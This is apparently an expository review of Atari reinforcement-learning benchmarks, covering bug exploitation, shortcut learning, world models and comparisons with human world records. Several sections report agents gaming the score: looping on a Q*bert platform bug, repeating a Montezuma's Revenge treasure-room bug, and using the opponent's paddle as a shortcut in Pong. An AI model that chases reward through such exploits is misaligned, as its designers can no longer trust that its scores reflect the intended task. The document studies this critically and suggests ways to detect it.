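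Their agents on Alien pick up an item that makes them invincible and go to the spot where enemies appear, which earns points quickly. But the agents can't detect when the invincibility ends. The best agent averaged 5,879 points, 85% of the human level.

On Q\*bert, Seaquest and Alien, training favored whatever earned points soonest and most reliably. The score this produced depended on the game. An agent earned nearly a million points from the blinking platforms in Q\*bert, but fewer than three thousand from staying at the bottom of the sea in Seaquest.

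### Why a search for points finds errors

A person who plays Q\*bert knows from the first minute that the aim is to color the pyramid and go on to the next level. If the platforms blinked and the level didn't end, most players would conclude that the game was broken. An agent gets only the screen and the points, and neither shows which points come from a program error.

An evolution run also tries far more variations than a person would. It plays 798 games per round for perhaps a thousand rounds or more, which comes to around a million games. Most of the variations are useless, but if one copy triggers a bug worth hundreds of thousands of points, it will rank first in its round.

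The ranking limits how much one lucky game can change the network. The best copy gets about 8% of the total weight, whether it won by ten points or by a million. If only one copy in 798 can trigger a bug, the behavior that triggers it may therefore disappear. It spreads if the network moves far enough toward that copy for more copies to trigger the bug in the next round.

Go-Explore's archive amplifies a bug in a different way. When the search reaches a known position with a higher score than before, it replaces the stored version and resets the count of how often it has explored from there. Each extra gem collected in the broken treasure room can therefore reset the count for an old position and send the search back to it. The version of Go-Explore that used the level number spent less time on the bug because it preferred positions on the highest level it had reached. Human players assume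 that the goal is to get further, and this preference gave the search a small part of that assumption.

### Whether repeating a bug takes skill

Finding and repeating a bug is arguably an achievement in itself. The middle-room loop requires the agent to fetch a key, cross dangerous rooms alive, and jump off a rope at the right moment. An agent that could do this a hundred times in a row would have precise control over its character, even if the points came from a programming error.

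This is a fair point about repeating a bug, but it applies much less to finding one. Go-Explore found the treasure-room bug by taking random actions from saved positions, so it only needed enough attempts.

Even repeated success can reflect less skill than it appears to, because the agent may have memorized its moves. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) tested for this by evolving some networks that received a fixed pattern of random noise in place of the game screen. Such a network receives no information from the screen, so anything it achieves must come from memorized moves.

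Chrabaszcz's team started each test game with up to 30 random no-ops, but these may have made little difference on Q\*bert. After the shorter of the two training periods, each of the three agents got the same score in all 30 of its games; one, for example, scored 8,000 every time. The agent that found the bug was more sensitive to the start and failed in most of its games. It seems to have learned a narrow routine that sometimes works rather than mastered the bug. Its hopping after it triggered the bug also seemed random, so it may have needed little control to keep scoring.

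Sticky actions would be a better test. Salimans and Chen's agent coped well with random no-ops, but its score dropped from 74,500 points to about 10,000 with sticky actions. Mhammedi and Cohan's agents, which wait for the key, got their scores with sticky actions. They must be reacting to what happens on the screen, which makes the case for their skill much stronger than the case for skill on Q\*bert.

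### Signs of a bug in published results

A sudden jump in the score is the easiest sign of a program error to notice. None of the three Q\*bert agents averaged more than 8,000 points after the shorter training period, and the best earlier result was around 24,000, so an average of 263,242 is hard to explain by slightly better play. But real progress can also cause sudden jumps. Once Go-Explore's networks could finish the third level of Montezuma's Revenge, they could also play the nearly identical levels after it, and their scores rose into the hundreds of thousands.

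Large differences in score between training runs, or between games of the same agent, can be a sign of a bug. On Q\*bert, the best run averaged 16 times as much as the next, and its standard deviation was larger than its average. When no score can be negative, this means that a few huge games are pulling up the average. The median would have revealed the problem immediately. But scores can also vary this much without a bug. The same team's best Breakout agent had a standard deviation of 158 and an average of 105.7 because a good strategy failed from some starting conditions. And a bug may cause no variation if every agent finds it, as nearly all the successful Go-Explore searches did.

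Progress through the game is often more informative than the score. Scoring nearly a million points on the first level of Q\*bert is more suspicious than scoring 18 million over 1,441 levels of Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers could easily record the levels reached, but most results tables don't list them.

Video can confirm that a suspiciously high score came from unusual play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published recordings of both Q\*bert behaviors, and even a viewer who knows nothing about evolution strategies can see that blinking platforms are not normal play. But a single video can also mislead, since researchers tend to show the best game. To interpret the Q\*bert video, a viewer also needs to know that 22 of 30 games went differently.

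A list of the agent's button presses would be even more useful, because anyone who also had the starting position and any random settings could replay the game exactly. Feeding the same inputs to an original console would also show whether the Q\*bert bug is in the cartridge or the emulator, though each input would have to arrive on the same frame.

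## Breakout and Pong: what the skill is and whether it survives a changed game

DQN got its third-highest percentage of the 2015 test on Breakout, and it earned the points there with play that most people would call good. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks at the top. Every brick the ball hits disappears and scores points, and a player who lets the ball past loses one of five lives. In van Hasselt and colleagues' list of the 2015 scores, DQN averages 401.2 points, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7:

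human-normalized score = 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%

Random play scores so few points on Breakout that the percentage stays close to the plain ratio of 12.6. Using a later human reference score of 30.5 would only raise it to 1,387%. Players usually give the maximum score as 864 points, from two walls worth 432 points each, so DQN's average is slightly less than the value of one wall.

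### From following the ball to digging a tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues traced how this skill develops. They trained six networks on Breakout and saved a copy of each after every one of 200 training rounds. With the heatmap method they also used on Video Pinball, they measured how strongly each copy's estimates depended on the ball, the paddle, and any gap in the outermost columns of bricks:

relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole picture) × (area of the picture / area of the object)

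A value of 1 means the object matters as much as an average patch of the same size. Every copy received the same 1,000 screens, half from early and half from late in a game that a fully trained network played. The copies from early in training therefore received screens showing tunnels they could not yet have dug.

The networks responded to the ball first, before they could control the paddle well enough to play, probably because a ball that hits a brick earns points immediately. They began responding to the paddle a few rounds later. The paddle affects the score less directly, since returning the ball earns nothing until the ball reaches the bricks. After 40 to 50 rounds, the networks began to respond to the corners of the wall and to dig tunnels there. This response leveled off around round 80.

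A fully trained agent goes through similar stages within a single game. At first it mostly follows the ball. When the ball hits the third row of bricks, its speed doubles, and the agent starts aiming at the leftmost column. Once the agent has opened a gap there, it sends the ball through, and the ball bounces around above the wall, clearing bricks without any action from the agent.

Mnih and colleagues call tunnelling through the wall "the optimal strategy", and they show that DQN's value estimate rises before the ball breaks through. The network predicts a value of about 17 while the agent is clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball is about to break through, and more than 23 once it has. The bricks near the top are worth more points, but reward clipping removes this difference from the rewards the agent is trained on. The agent must have learned to tunnel because the ball then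 hits many bricks quickly and is less likely to get past the paddle.

Lapuschkin's team say that digging a tunnel looks like planning, because the agent works towards a position that helps it score later, but that one could also attribute the intelligence to the design of the training, which rewards patience. The second reading seems closer to how DQN works, since the network never plays out possible futures before it moves. The tunnel brings points within seconds, which is soon enough for DQN's discounted estimates to pick up. Tunnelling is still a real strategy in the sense that the agent aims for the gap and uses it.

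The strategy also depends on good basic control. A smaller network, with one fully connected layer instead of two, learned to follow the ball but missed about one return in four, and its estimates never came to depend on the tunnel. Digging through six rows of bricks takes at least six hits, and at that miss rate the network would make six returns in a row less than a fifth of the time. It therefore probably had few chances to learn how valuable a tunnel is.

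### The ball the agent cannot serve

The same agent can get stuck on something a beginner would handle easily. After losing a ball, the player must press the fire button to get a new one. The trained agent did not press it when the wall was nearly gone and the paddle was not near the center.

Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded one such case step by step:

1. The ball falls towards the right, and the agent moves the paddle after it.
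2. The agent misses, and the ball leaves the screen. The paddle is now half hidden at the right edge.
3. The network again rates "move right" highest, but the paddle can't go any further.
4. Nothing on the screen changes, so the network receives the same input and makes the same choice, indefinitely.

Early in training, the agent often lost balls in front of a nearly full wall, and it learned to press fire in that situation. It had rarely lost a ball in front of a nearly empty wall, and what it had learned didn't transfer to that case.

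Random actions hide this flaw in the score. The team's agent chose at random among four actions 10% of the time, so at 15 decisions per second it would press fire by accident every 2.7 seconds on average. With the 5% of random actions in the 2015 test, the wait would be about five seconds. A stall this short has little effect on the score, so readers can't detect it from the results table.

### Memorized moves and sticky actions

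An agent could in principle dig a tunnel without looking at the ball, by replaying a memorized sequence of moves. The sticky actions that Machado and colleagues recommend are a good test for this. With them, each change of action has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so a sequence with ten changes runs exactly as planned only about 6% of the time, and one with twenty changes about 0.3%.

Under this test the Brute fell to the level of random play on Space Invaders, while DQN kept its score. Breakout agents can also do well with sticky actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, reports an average of 391 points for an agent trained with PPO and 303 for one trained with IMPALA, so these agents must be reacting to the ball as it moves. All agent scores from this paper are averages over the middle half of the games,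 which keeps a few extreme games from distorting them.

But sticky actions do not expose every weakness. They would not free the stuck Breakout agent, for example, because repeating its previous action would only move it right again. They also can't show what on the screen an agent is reacting to, which turned out to matter in Pong.

### Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the agent plays against a paddle controlled by the game. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final score lies between −21 and 21, and no agent can reach an enormous percentage of human level.

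The opponent in Pong moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below, so its height on the screen is a good clue to the height of the ball. In a 2024 paper, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* summarizes, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents had learned to use this clue to catch and return the ball. The agents played worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

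Heatmaps had not revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would conclude that the agent was tracking everything that mattered. A heatmap can show that the opponent's paddle influences an estimate, but not that the agent uses it to locate the ball.

The 2025 paper repeats the test with a "lazy" opponent. The game's source code isn't public, so the team change values in the console's memory while the game runs. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's position with its previous one, so it stands still until the agent hits the ball. This removes the clue but doesn't make the ball harder to return.

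| Player | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with maps of the objects | 19 | 17 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| People with little practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |

DQN went from winning nearly every point to losing about 21 to 6. It had relied heavily on the opponent to tell where the ball was, but it evidently had other information too, because it still returned some balls.

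The drop alone doesn't prove that the agent relies on the opponent's position, because an opponent that stands still also produces unfamiliar screens, which could confuse an agent that had been watching the ball. The earlier result with a hidden opponent makes this shortcut more plausible, but hiding the opponent also produces unfamiliar screens. To separate the two explanations, researchers could move the opponent to a misleading height and check whether the agent's paddle follows it.

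Agents don't always learn the shortcut. IMPALA lost only three points, and an agent that received maps of the objects' locations instead of the ordinary picture lost only two. Neither had played against a lazy opponent before. But giving an agent the objects' locations doesn't reliably prevent the shortcut. Another PPO agent, which received them as a list of numbers, fell from 19 to −20.

### Simplified versions of seventeen games

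Delfosse's team tested 32 changes across 17 games using HackAtari, their collection of more than 200 altered games. They wanted changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. If an agent fails at a harder game, the difficulty may be the reason, but added difficulty can't explain a failure after the enemies are removed.

The agents were DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, two newer DQN variants, and several agents that receive information about objects. All trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames. The team then tested each agent over 30 games per version, with sticky actions and no further training. The human scores in the table come from a separate study with 128 people.

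| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 to 4 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 | 8 to 10 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 to −2 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 | −3 to −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 to 475 | 1,406 to 1,158 | 11,514 to 8,252 | 238 to 287 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 to 0 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 | 18 to 36 |
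| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay put | 5,431 to 198 | 301 to 9 | 281 to 0 | 1,373 to 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 to 19 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 | 460 to 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 to 268 | 1,836 to 0 | 951 to 0 | 2,626 to 12,192 |
| Asterix: the player becomes Obelix | 10,212 to 3,812 | 8,588 to 5,594 | 3,543 to 240,218 | 1,358 to 20,384 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 to 602 | 7,225 to 357 | 3,652 to 631 | 997 to 674 |

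Over all the changes, the typical human-normalized score of the pixel-based agents, which see only the ordinary picture, fell by 100 to 140 percentage points, except for IMPALA, which lost about 50 and stayed above the professional's level. The agents that receive information about objects lost about 20 to 70 points. (DQN's 123 on Breakout comes from a different trained network and a different test from its 401 in 2015.)

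The Breakout result shows how narrow the tunneling skill is. PPO lost almost all of its score when the ball and paddle changed color, but with all the bricks red instead, it scored 413, slightly more than before. After the ball and paddle changed color, the agent presumably still had its strategy but could no longer find the ball. On River Raid, a new color scheme left all five pixel-based agents tested, including PPO and IMPALA, with 234 to 721 points, less than the 1,476 that random button-pressing earned. Such changes barely affected the agents that received maps of the objects. One of them scored 371 on Breakout before the ball and paddle changed color and 390 after.

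In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and earns points for reaching it, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. According to the team, the agents concentrate on fighting and neglect the rescue. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points, so a lower score was to be expected. But people scored 2,431 points in the same version while the agents scored near zero, so the agents had apparently never learned to earn the points that remained. This did not show in their scores on the original game, because they earned far more by fighting than the human players did with any approach.

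### When nothing on the screen moves

Delfosse's team conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, choosing the right action for the wrong reason. This explains the Pong result well, but some of the other failures less convincingly. An agent that can't recognize a red boxer, for example, may have learned to identify its own boxer by one shade of grey, which was a good clue in the original game.

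Some of the zeros may have the same cause as the Breakout deadlock. In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road, and with the cars stopped, nothing moves unless the chicken does. If DQN rates standing still highest, the screen stays the same and DQN makes the same choice again. In other games the team removed the enemies, so they can't break such a stall either.

The test also replaced only one decision in a thousand with a random one, about one every 67 seconds, so chance gave the agents very little help. In the 2015 test, a random action came every 1.3 seconds on average. Repeating the simplified games with 5% random actions would show how many of the zero scores came from stalled agents. A stalled agent would still be failing at a trivial task, but its failure would be weak evidence about whether it understood the moving cars.

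The result on the one-pixel version of Space Invaders is harder to explain away. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314, although the change is so small that people often don't notice it and everything else moves as before. PPO's score hardly changed, and the score of a newer agent related to DQN rose slightly, so not all such agents are this sensitive. Scores varied a great deal from game to game, but DQN's uncertainty ranges for the two versions, 2,305 to 7,020 and 949 to 2,302, do not overlap.

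The general pattern has clear exceptions. On Star Gunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still, and IMPALA's rose from 166,881 to 878,106. Both agents could take advantage of an easier game, at least when it still looked much like the original.

It isn't clear why IMPALA does better. The researchers think several features of its training may help, and it also uses a larger network than DQN. The paper describes PPO's network as the DQN design in the main text but as an IMPALA-style design in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain IMPALA's advantage, since PPO failed on most of the same changes.

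None of this directly tests the benchmark's most extreme scores. HackAtari doesn't include Video Pinball. It has three versions of Yars' Revenge, in which the enemy, the shield, or both stop moving, but Delfosse's team didn't test any agents on them.

### How fair the comparison with people is

The people in the study were not professional testers. Delfosse's team recruited them online, gave each person one game, and let them practice for 10 to 15 minutes. Each person then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. The team measured the change in performance as

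change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

By this formula, DQN's score on Pong with the lazy opponent fell by 86%, while the human players improved by 55%. People improved on 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, although the agents' scores on the new Ms. Pac-Man maze fell by a larger percentage.

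The order of play favors the human results. Everyone played the changed version last, after about 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and no group played the original twice for comparison. A red ball shouldn't make Breakout easier, so the rise from 8 points to 10 probably reflects practice or chance. People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents could not.

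The percentages also don't show how low some of the human scores were. In Boxing, the human score rose from −2.75 to −0.93, which counts as a 53% improvement, but random play scored about 1 in both versions. Each game had only around eight participants, and their scores varied widely.

Better experimental controls would probably shrink the human improvements, but they are very unlikely to turn them into losses as large as the agents'. With the cars stopped on Freeway, people roughly doubled their score while DQN fell from 27 to 0, and practice can't plausibly explain that difference. The evidence is strong that people adapt to these changes and most of the agents don't.

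This finding concerns adaptation, and the agents sometimes still outscored people after the game changed. On Space Invaders with the shields moved by three pixels, DQN scored 475 and the human players scored 287. On the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, DQN and the human players had similar scores. But on Breakout, PPO outscored people with half an hour's practice by more than 380 points in the original game and trailed them by six when the ball was red.

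### Agents that learn a model of Pong

Some newer agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from earlier screens and actions. They practice inside this simulation between sessions with the real game. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether five such agents (DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM) know how Pong works.

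The researchers first trained each agent in the usual way, with 100,000 steps of real play, or a little under two hours at 15 decisions per second. They then froze its world model, discarded the part that chooses actions, and trained a new player from scratch entirely inside the frozen model. Finally, they tested the new player on 20 games of real Pong.

| Agent | Original player | New player trained in the frozen model |
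|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The player trained inside STORM's model lost every point of every game. If the simulations had been accurate, the new players should have done about as well as the old ones, which had learned by the same procedure.

The errors were easy to see when the team let an unrelated Pong agent play inside the simulations. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, a paddle disappeared, and one model didn't respond properly to the player's actions. The same simulations had looked consistent when the original players used them. Each model had apparently learned to predict the situations its own player got into, and its predictions were wrong when another agent played differently.

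The team's proposed explanation is that the simulation only needs to be accurate near the agent's current way of playing, because new experience from the real game keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the simulations partway through training and let the agents keep learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, and Simulus didn't get worse at all. STORM showed no steady pattern. The explanation therefore seems to apply to only some of the agents.

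The main Pong results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern extends to other games. The new players scored lower than the originals in 22 or 23 of 26 games for three of the agents, and in all 26 for STORM. The team left out DIAMOND because of the computing it required.

This test is different from changing the opponent or the colors. Simulus does win at Pong by nearly 21 points, but that score is poor evidence that it has learned how the ball moves in general, even though a network inside it was trained to predict that motion.

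### Whether anyone asked the agents to transfer

One defense of these agents is that they did what their training rewarded. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested it on the same, unchanged game, whereas people have seen balls of many colors before they first play Breakout. In the original Pong, the opponent's position is a reliable guide to the ball, so it makes sense for an agent to use it, as a cricket batter uses the bowler's arm.

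This is a good defense of the scores, since a network that averages 401 points on Breakout does so regardless of how it plays when the ball turns red. It is a weaker defense of broader claims. The introduction to the 2015 paper describes agents that must "generalize past experience to new situations", and its evidence for this concerns new positions within the same game. For example, the network responded similarly to Space Invaders screens from its own play and from a person's play. That shows some generality, but much less than a reader might infer from the word "situations".

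The defense also doesn't explain why some agents trained on one fixed game cope with changes much better than others. The PPO agent with maps of the objects had trained with only the normal opponent and the usual colors, yet it kept nearly all its skill at Pong and Breakout when these changed. But someone had to tell it what counts as an object, so it started with some of the knowledge that people bring to a game.

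More varied training would help the pixel-based agents only if it stopped a misleading clue from predicting the reward. If the ball's brightness changed from game to game, an agent could no longer rely on one shade. But a thousand Pong games with different colors would leave the opponent's position as informative as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes such randomization as a partial defense, and cites work in which agents trained on many computer-generated levels still learned the wrong goal.

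Lu and colleagues managed a partial repair by changing what the training emphasizes. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a world model can get it badly wrong and still predict most of the picture correctly. They added a penalty for errors in the ball's region alone:

total error = usual error + weight × average squared error over the ball's pixels

With this penalty, new players trained on the simulated pictures improved from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. DreamerV3 and TWISTER also improved, while STORM stayed at −21. The team chose the weight for each model using the same Pong scores they then reported, so the gains look somewhat better than they would in a fresh test. Even the best result was a narrow loss, and the method needed a person to specify that the ball mattered.

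HackAtari's changes barely slow the games down, so researchers could train agents on some versions and test them on others. Delfosse's team prefer to train only on the original game, partly because agents might otherwise learn the particular changes in the collection. Keeping the test versions out of training would reduce that risk. It would also answer the defender's complaint, since training would have rewarded skills that transfer.

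## The same agents against human world records

The people who tried the altered games had about half an hour of practice, and the professional tester behind the usual 100% had about two hours. Neither shows how well a person can play after months or years with one game. For that, Toromanoff and colleagues turned to world records. They took the records for 58 Atari games from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game high scores, and put them in place of the tester's scores:

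record-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / |record − random|

These records have a median of about 4,400% on the usual scale, compared with about 200% for Rainbow's published scores. On the new scale, Rainbow's median is 4.2%, so in half of the games it covered less than a twentieth of the distance from random play to the best known human score.

### The SABER rules

The records are part of a wider proposal called SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for General Reinforcement Learning. Its rules for training and testing build on the recommendations of Machado's team:

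- The emulator uses sticky actions.
- The agent chooses among all 18 actions, even in games that need only a few.
- A training game continues until the last life is gone, and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training games after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so they can't pick out the best network afterwards.

The main addition is a pair of time rules. A game can last up to 100 hours, which is practically as long as the agent survives, but it ends after five minutes without a reward. Toromanoff and his co-authors consider the long limit necessary because people took several hours to set their records and could not have done so in 30 minutes.

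SABER also sorts results into classes. An agent is "failing" if it scores below 1% of the record, "poor" below 10%, "medium" below 50%, "fair" below 100%, and superhuman only above 100%.

### From 50,000% to 1%

The table applies both scales to five well-known results, using the random, tester and record scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list.

| Game and agent | Agent's average | World record | Human-normalized score | Record-normalized score |
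|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball, R2D2 (Bandit) | 999,646 | 89,218,328 | 50,538% | 1.1% |
| Asterix, R2D2 (Bandit) | 999,354 | 1,000,000 | 12,132% | 99.9% |
| Yars' Revenge, Agent57 | 998,532 | 15,000,105 | 1,940% | 6.6% |
| Breakout, DQN | 401 | 864 | 1,378% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, DQN | 1,976 | 621,535 | 120% | 0.3% |

For Yars' Revenge, the calculation is

100 × (998,532.4 − 3,271.4) / (15,000,105 − 3,271.4) = 6.6%

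The low percentages on Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge are unfair to the agents because their games stopped after 30 minutes and their recorded scores apparently could not exceed 999,999. That cap limits the record-normalized score to 1.10% on Video Pinball and 6.65% on Yars' Revenge, and both agents nearly reached the maximum. On Asterix, nearly the same number of points counts as 99.9% because the human record is also at the counter's limit.

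Longer games alone probably don't explain the whole gap on Video Pinball. Steven Germershausen scored 91.9 million points, a slightly higher record from another list, in about 12 hours. That is 140 times the retrained Rainbow's average in 30 minutes. He played 24 times as long, so he scored nearly six times as many points per minute. Even without a practical time limit, Rainbow's average was 2.4% of the way to the Twin Galaxies record.

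R2D2 and Agent57 are stronger agents, but their scores don't show how they would do in a 12-hour game. An agent that matched Germershausen's pace would reach a million points in under eight minutes. It would then have to stop scoring or lose its total to a rollover, so the usual test could not distinguish it from an agent that took the full half hour to get there.

On Space Invaders, the gap reflects a real difference in how long the agent and the record holder can survive, and has little to do with the time limit or the score counter. The retrained Rainbow died within five minutes and scored 2,765 points, 0.4% of the way to the record.

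In River Raid, the player flies a plane that needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player continue. Toromanoff's team say that current agents don't learn to collect the containers, so they die early. Rainbow-IQN averaged 15,656 points without a time limit, compared with a human record of one million.

### How much the time limit matters

The team tested Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN after 200 million frames of training, with three time limits:

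| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median record-normalized score | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow-IQN, median record-normalized score | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Extra time barely changed the medians, but it decided most of the wins over human records. The four games where Rainbow-IQN beat the record are Atlantis, Asteroids, Defender and Up 'n Down. On Up 'n Down, it averaged 110,908 points against a record of 82,840. On the other three, it played endlessly, which the team counts as 200% of the record in its averages.

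This is reasonable for Atlantis. At the retrained Rainbow's pace, an agent would pass the record of 10.6 million points in about six hours. It is more doubtful for Defender, where Rainbow averaged only about 500 points per minute after the first five minutes. At that pace, an agent would score about 3 million points in 100 hours, half the human record of 6 million. The average may understate the pace of the games that lasted longest, but an agent that could play Defender endlessly still might not beat the record in any reasonable time.

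The stricter rules also lowered the scores. With a 30-minute limit, the original Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.20%, compared with 2.61% for the retrained version. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that this loss of 1.59 percentage points is close to the 1.8 points that Rainbow's six improvements add to DQN's score under equal rules. Several rules changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered most.

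Small differences between agents mean little at such low percentages. Without a time limit, Rainbow-IQN's median is 0.3 percentage points higher than Rainbow's. Across five training runs on 14 of the games, the medians had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The team consider this variation small enough to support their claim that Rainbow-IQN is better, but they trained each agent only once on the other games.

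*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* adopts the world records but rejects the long time limit. Its author, Fan, argues that a 30-minute limit forces an agent to score quickly, and that in some games, such as Kangaroo, an agent can loop forever. The five-minute rule would not stop a loop that keeps earning points. Toromanoff's agents found such loops, for example on Bank Heist, where Rainbow learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly. But Rainbow-IQN's games of Kangaroo ended even without a time limit, averaging 9,567 points.

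A 30-minute limit is defensible for comparing agents with each other, but it makes little sense for comparing them with records from games that lasted many hours. At Germershausen's average pace, half an hour of Video Pinball would yield 3.8 million points. That is about 4% of the way to the Twin Galaxies record, which would rate one of the best players in the world as "poor" at the game.

### Agents that beat the records

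Fan and Xiao report that GDI-H3, the stronger of their two agents, surpassed 22 human world records after 200 million frames of training. Its published scores beat 16 of the records listed by Toromanoff's team and tie four, on Chopper Command and on Boxing, Breakout and Pong, where no higher score is possible. The other two of the 22 are probably Double Dunk and Tennis, for which Toromanoff's list has no record. Fan's measure counts a tie as a broken record, while SABER requires a higher score.

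GDI-H3 scored 999,999 on Asterix, one point below the human world record, and 1,000,000 on Seaquest, one point above the record for that game. Both differences could come from how someone rounded the score when the counter had reached its maximum.

GDI-H3 beat other records by wide margins, even though it had only 30 minutes per game. It scored 966,590 on Up 'n Down, nearly 12 times the record, and 620,780 on James Bond, against a record of 45,550. The James Bond score may come from the kind of delay that R2D2 (Bandit) used there, so it isn't clear that GDI-H3 gets through the game better than a person does.

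Over the 54 games that appear in both lists, GDI-H3's median record-normalized score is about 46%, much higher than Rainbow's 3% to 4% even allowing for differences in the rules. Yet GDI-H3 scores below 10% in 18 of those games. In some of them, such as Video Pinball, the test itself limits the agent's score. But the score counter can't explain GDI-H3's average of 11,573 points on Ms. Pac-Man, where the record is 290,090.

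The *Review* says that current agents had left at least 35 of 57 records unbroken. GDI-H3 broke 22, so this figure seems to count only the records that GDI-H3 missed. In the same review, MuZero's scores beat the records Toromanoff lists for Alien, Frostbite and Fishing Derby, but GDI-H3's do not. Together, the agents had therefore broken at least three more records than the review suggests.

*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports that a later agent, LBC, scored 151,730 points on Q\*bert, compared with 28,657 for GDI-H3, and 81,473 on Name This Game, more than three times the human record. But its average scores on Phoenix, Road Runner, Star Gunner, Up 'n Down and Video Pinball are all exactly 999,999. Identical averages in five different games must come from a cap on the score, and on Phoenix, Road Runner and Video Pinball that cap is well below the human record.

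*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC averaged 76.67% of the human world records, with each game capped at 200%, and concludes that no agent had yet passed 80% by this measure. The cap limits how much the highest scores raise the mean, but a game at 200% can still offset one near zero, so the mean doesn't imply that LBC typically gets three quarters of the way to the record.

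### How good a reference a record is

Toromanoff's team justify using human world records by noting that programs such as AlphaGo played against human champions. That is a good argument for using the best players, but AlphaGo and its opponent played the same game under the same rules, while an Atari record and an agent's score come from separate tests.

The most important difference is that a record is one person's best game, while an agent's score is an average. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score of Go-Explore's second version is 55% of the human record of 1,219,200, but its best game, at 18 million points, is almost 15 times the record. It would be fairer to compare the agent's average with the record holder's average over many games, but high-score lists don't usually include one.

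Record holders are also self-selected, because people who are good at a game and enjoy it are more likely to spend months on it and submit a score. This helps if the aim is to find the limit of human ability, but a record depends on how many people have seriously tried. The record is about 5,000 times the tester's score on Video Pinball, but only three times the tester's score on Name This Game. Some games may offer less room for improvement, but others may have attracted few determined players, which would make their records easier for an agent to beat.

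Several entries in Toromanoff's list have more specific problems:

- Seven records are exactly 999,999 or 1,000,000, including those for Beam Rider, River Raid and Seaquest. They probably show where the counter or the players' interest ran out, and the same players might have gone on for hours.
- Four records are extrapolations, for Boxing, Enduro, Pong and Skiing, because Twin Galaxies listed a time, a distance or some other measure instead of the game's points. GDI-H3's victory on Enduro is over an estimated 9,500 points.
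- The list doesn't give the game variation or difficulty setting for each record. Yars' Revenge and Video Pinball both have several variations, and a record from another variation would not be a fair target.
- The records date from July 2019, and people have had time to improve on them since.

The list also doesn't show how the players earned their points, and a person can use a repetitive trick just as an agent can. Beating a record is therefore good evidence of a high score, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the record holder plays more skillfully.

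Recent papers still use the tester's scores, despite the case for world records. Lu and colleagues take their human references from a standard table and credit them to the 2015 DQN paper. Their reference for Seaquest is 42,054.7, more than twice the score in that paper, so it must come from the later set. Researchers also disagree on what to call this reference. Toromanoff's team label it a "beginner" baseline, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* calls the scale based on it "Expert HNS", for human-normalized score.

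*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) also keeps the tester's scores and calls anything above them superhuman. It adds a separate score for the main goal in each game's manual. This addresses a problem that comparisons with the tester or the world record can't, since an agent could beat any human score and still ignore that goal.

### Two hours, 38 days and 52 years

Agents and people also reach their scores after very different amounts of practice. The table shows play time per game and median human-normalized score for several agents, based on the training frames and scores in the *Review*. One of them, SimPLe, practices mostly inside a learned simulation of the game.

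| Player | Practice per game | Median human-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | about 2 hours | 100% |
| SimPLe | 4.6 hours | 6% |
| Rainbow | 38.5 days | 231% |
| GDI-H3 | 38.5 days | 1,146% |
| R2D2 | 5.3 years | 1,342% |
| MuZero | 10.6 years | 2,041% |
| Agent57 | 52.7 years | 1,933% |

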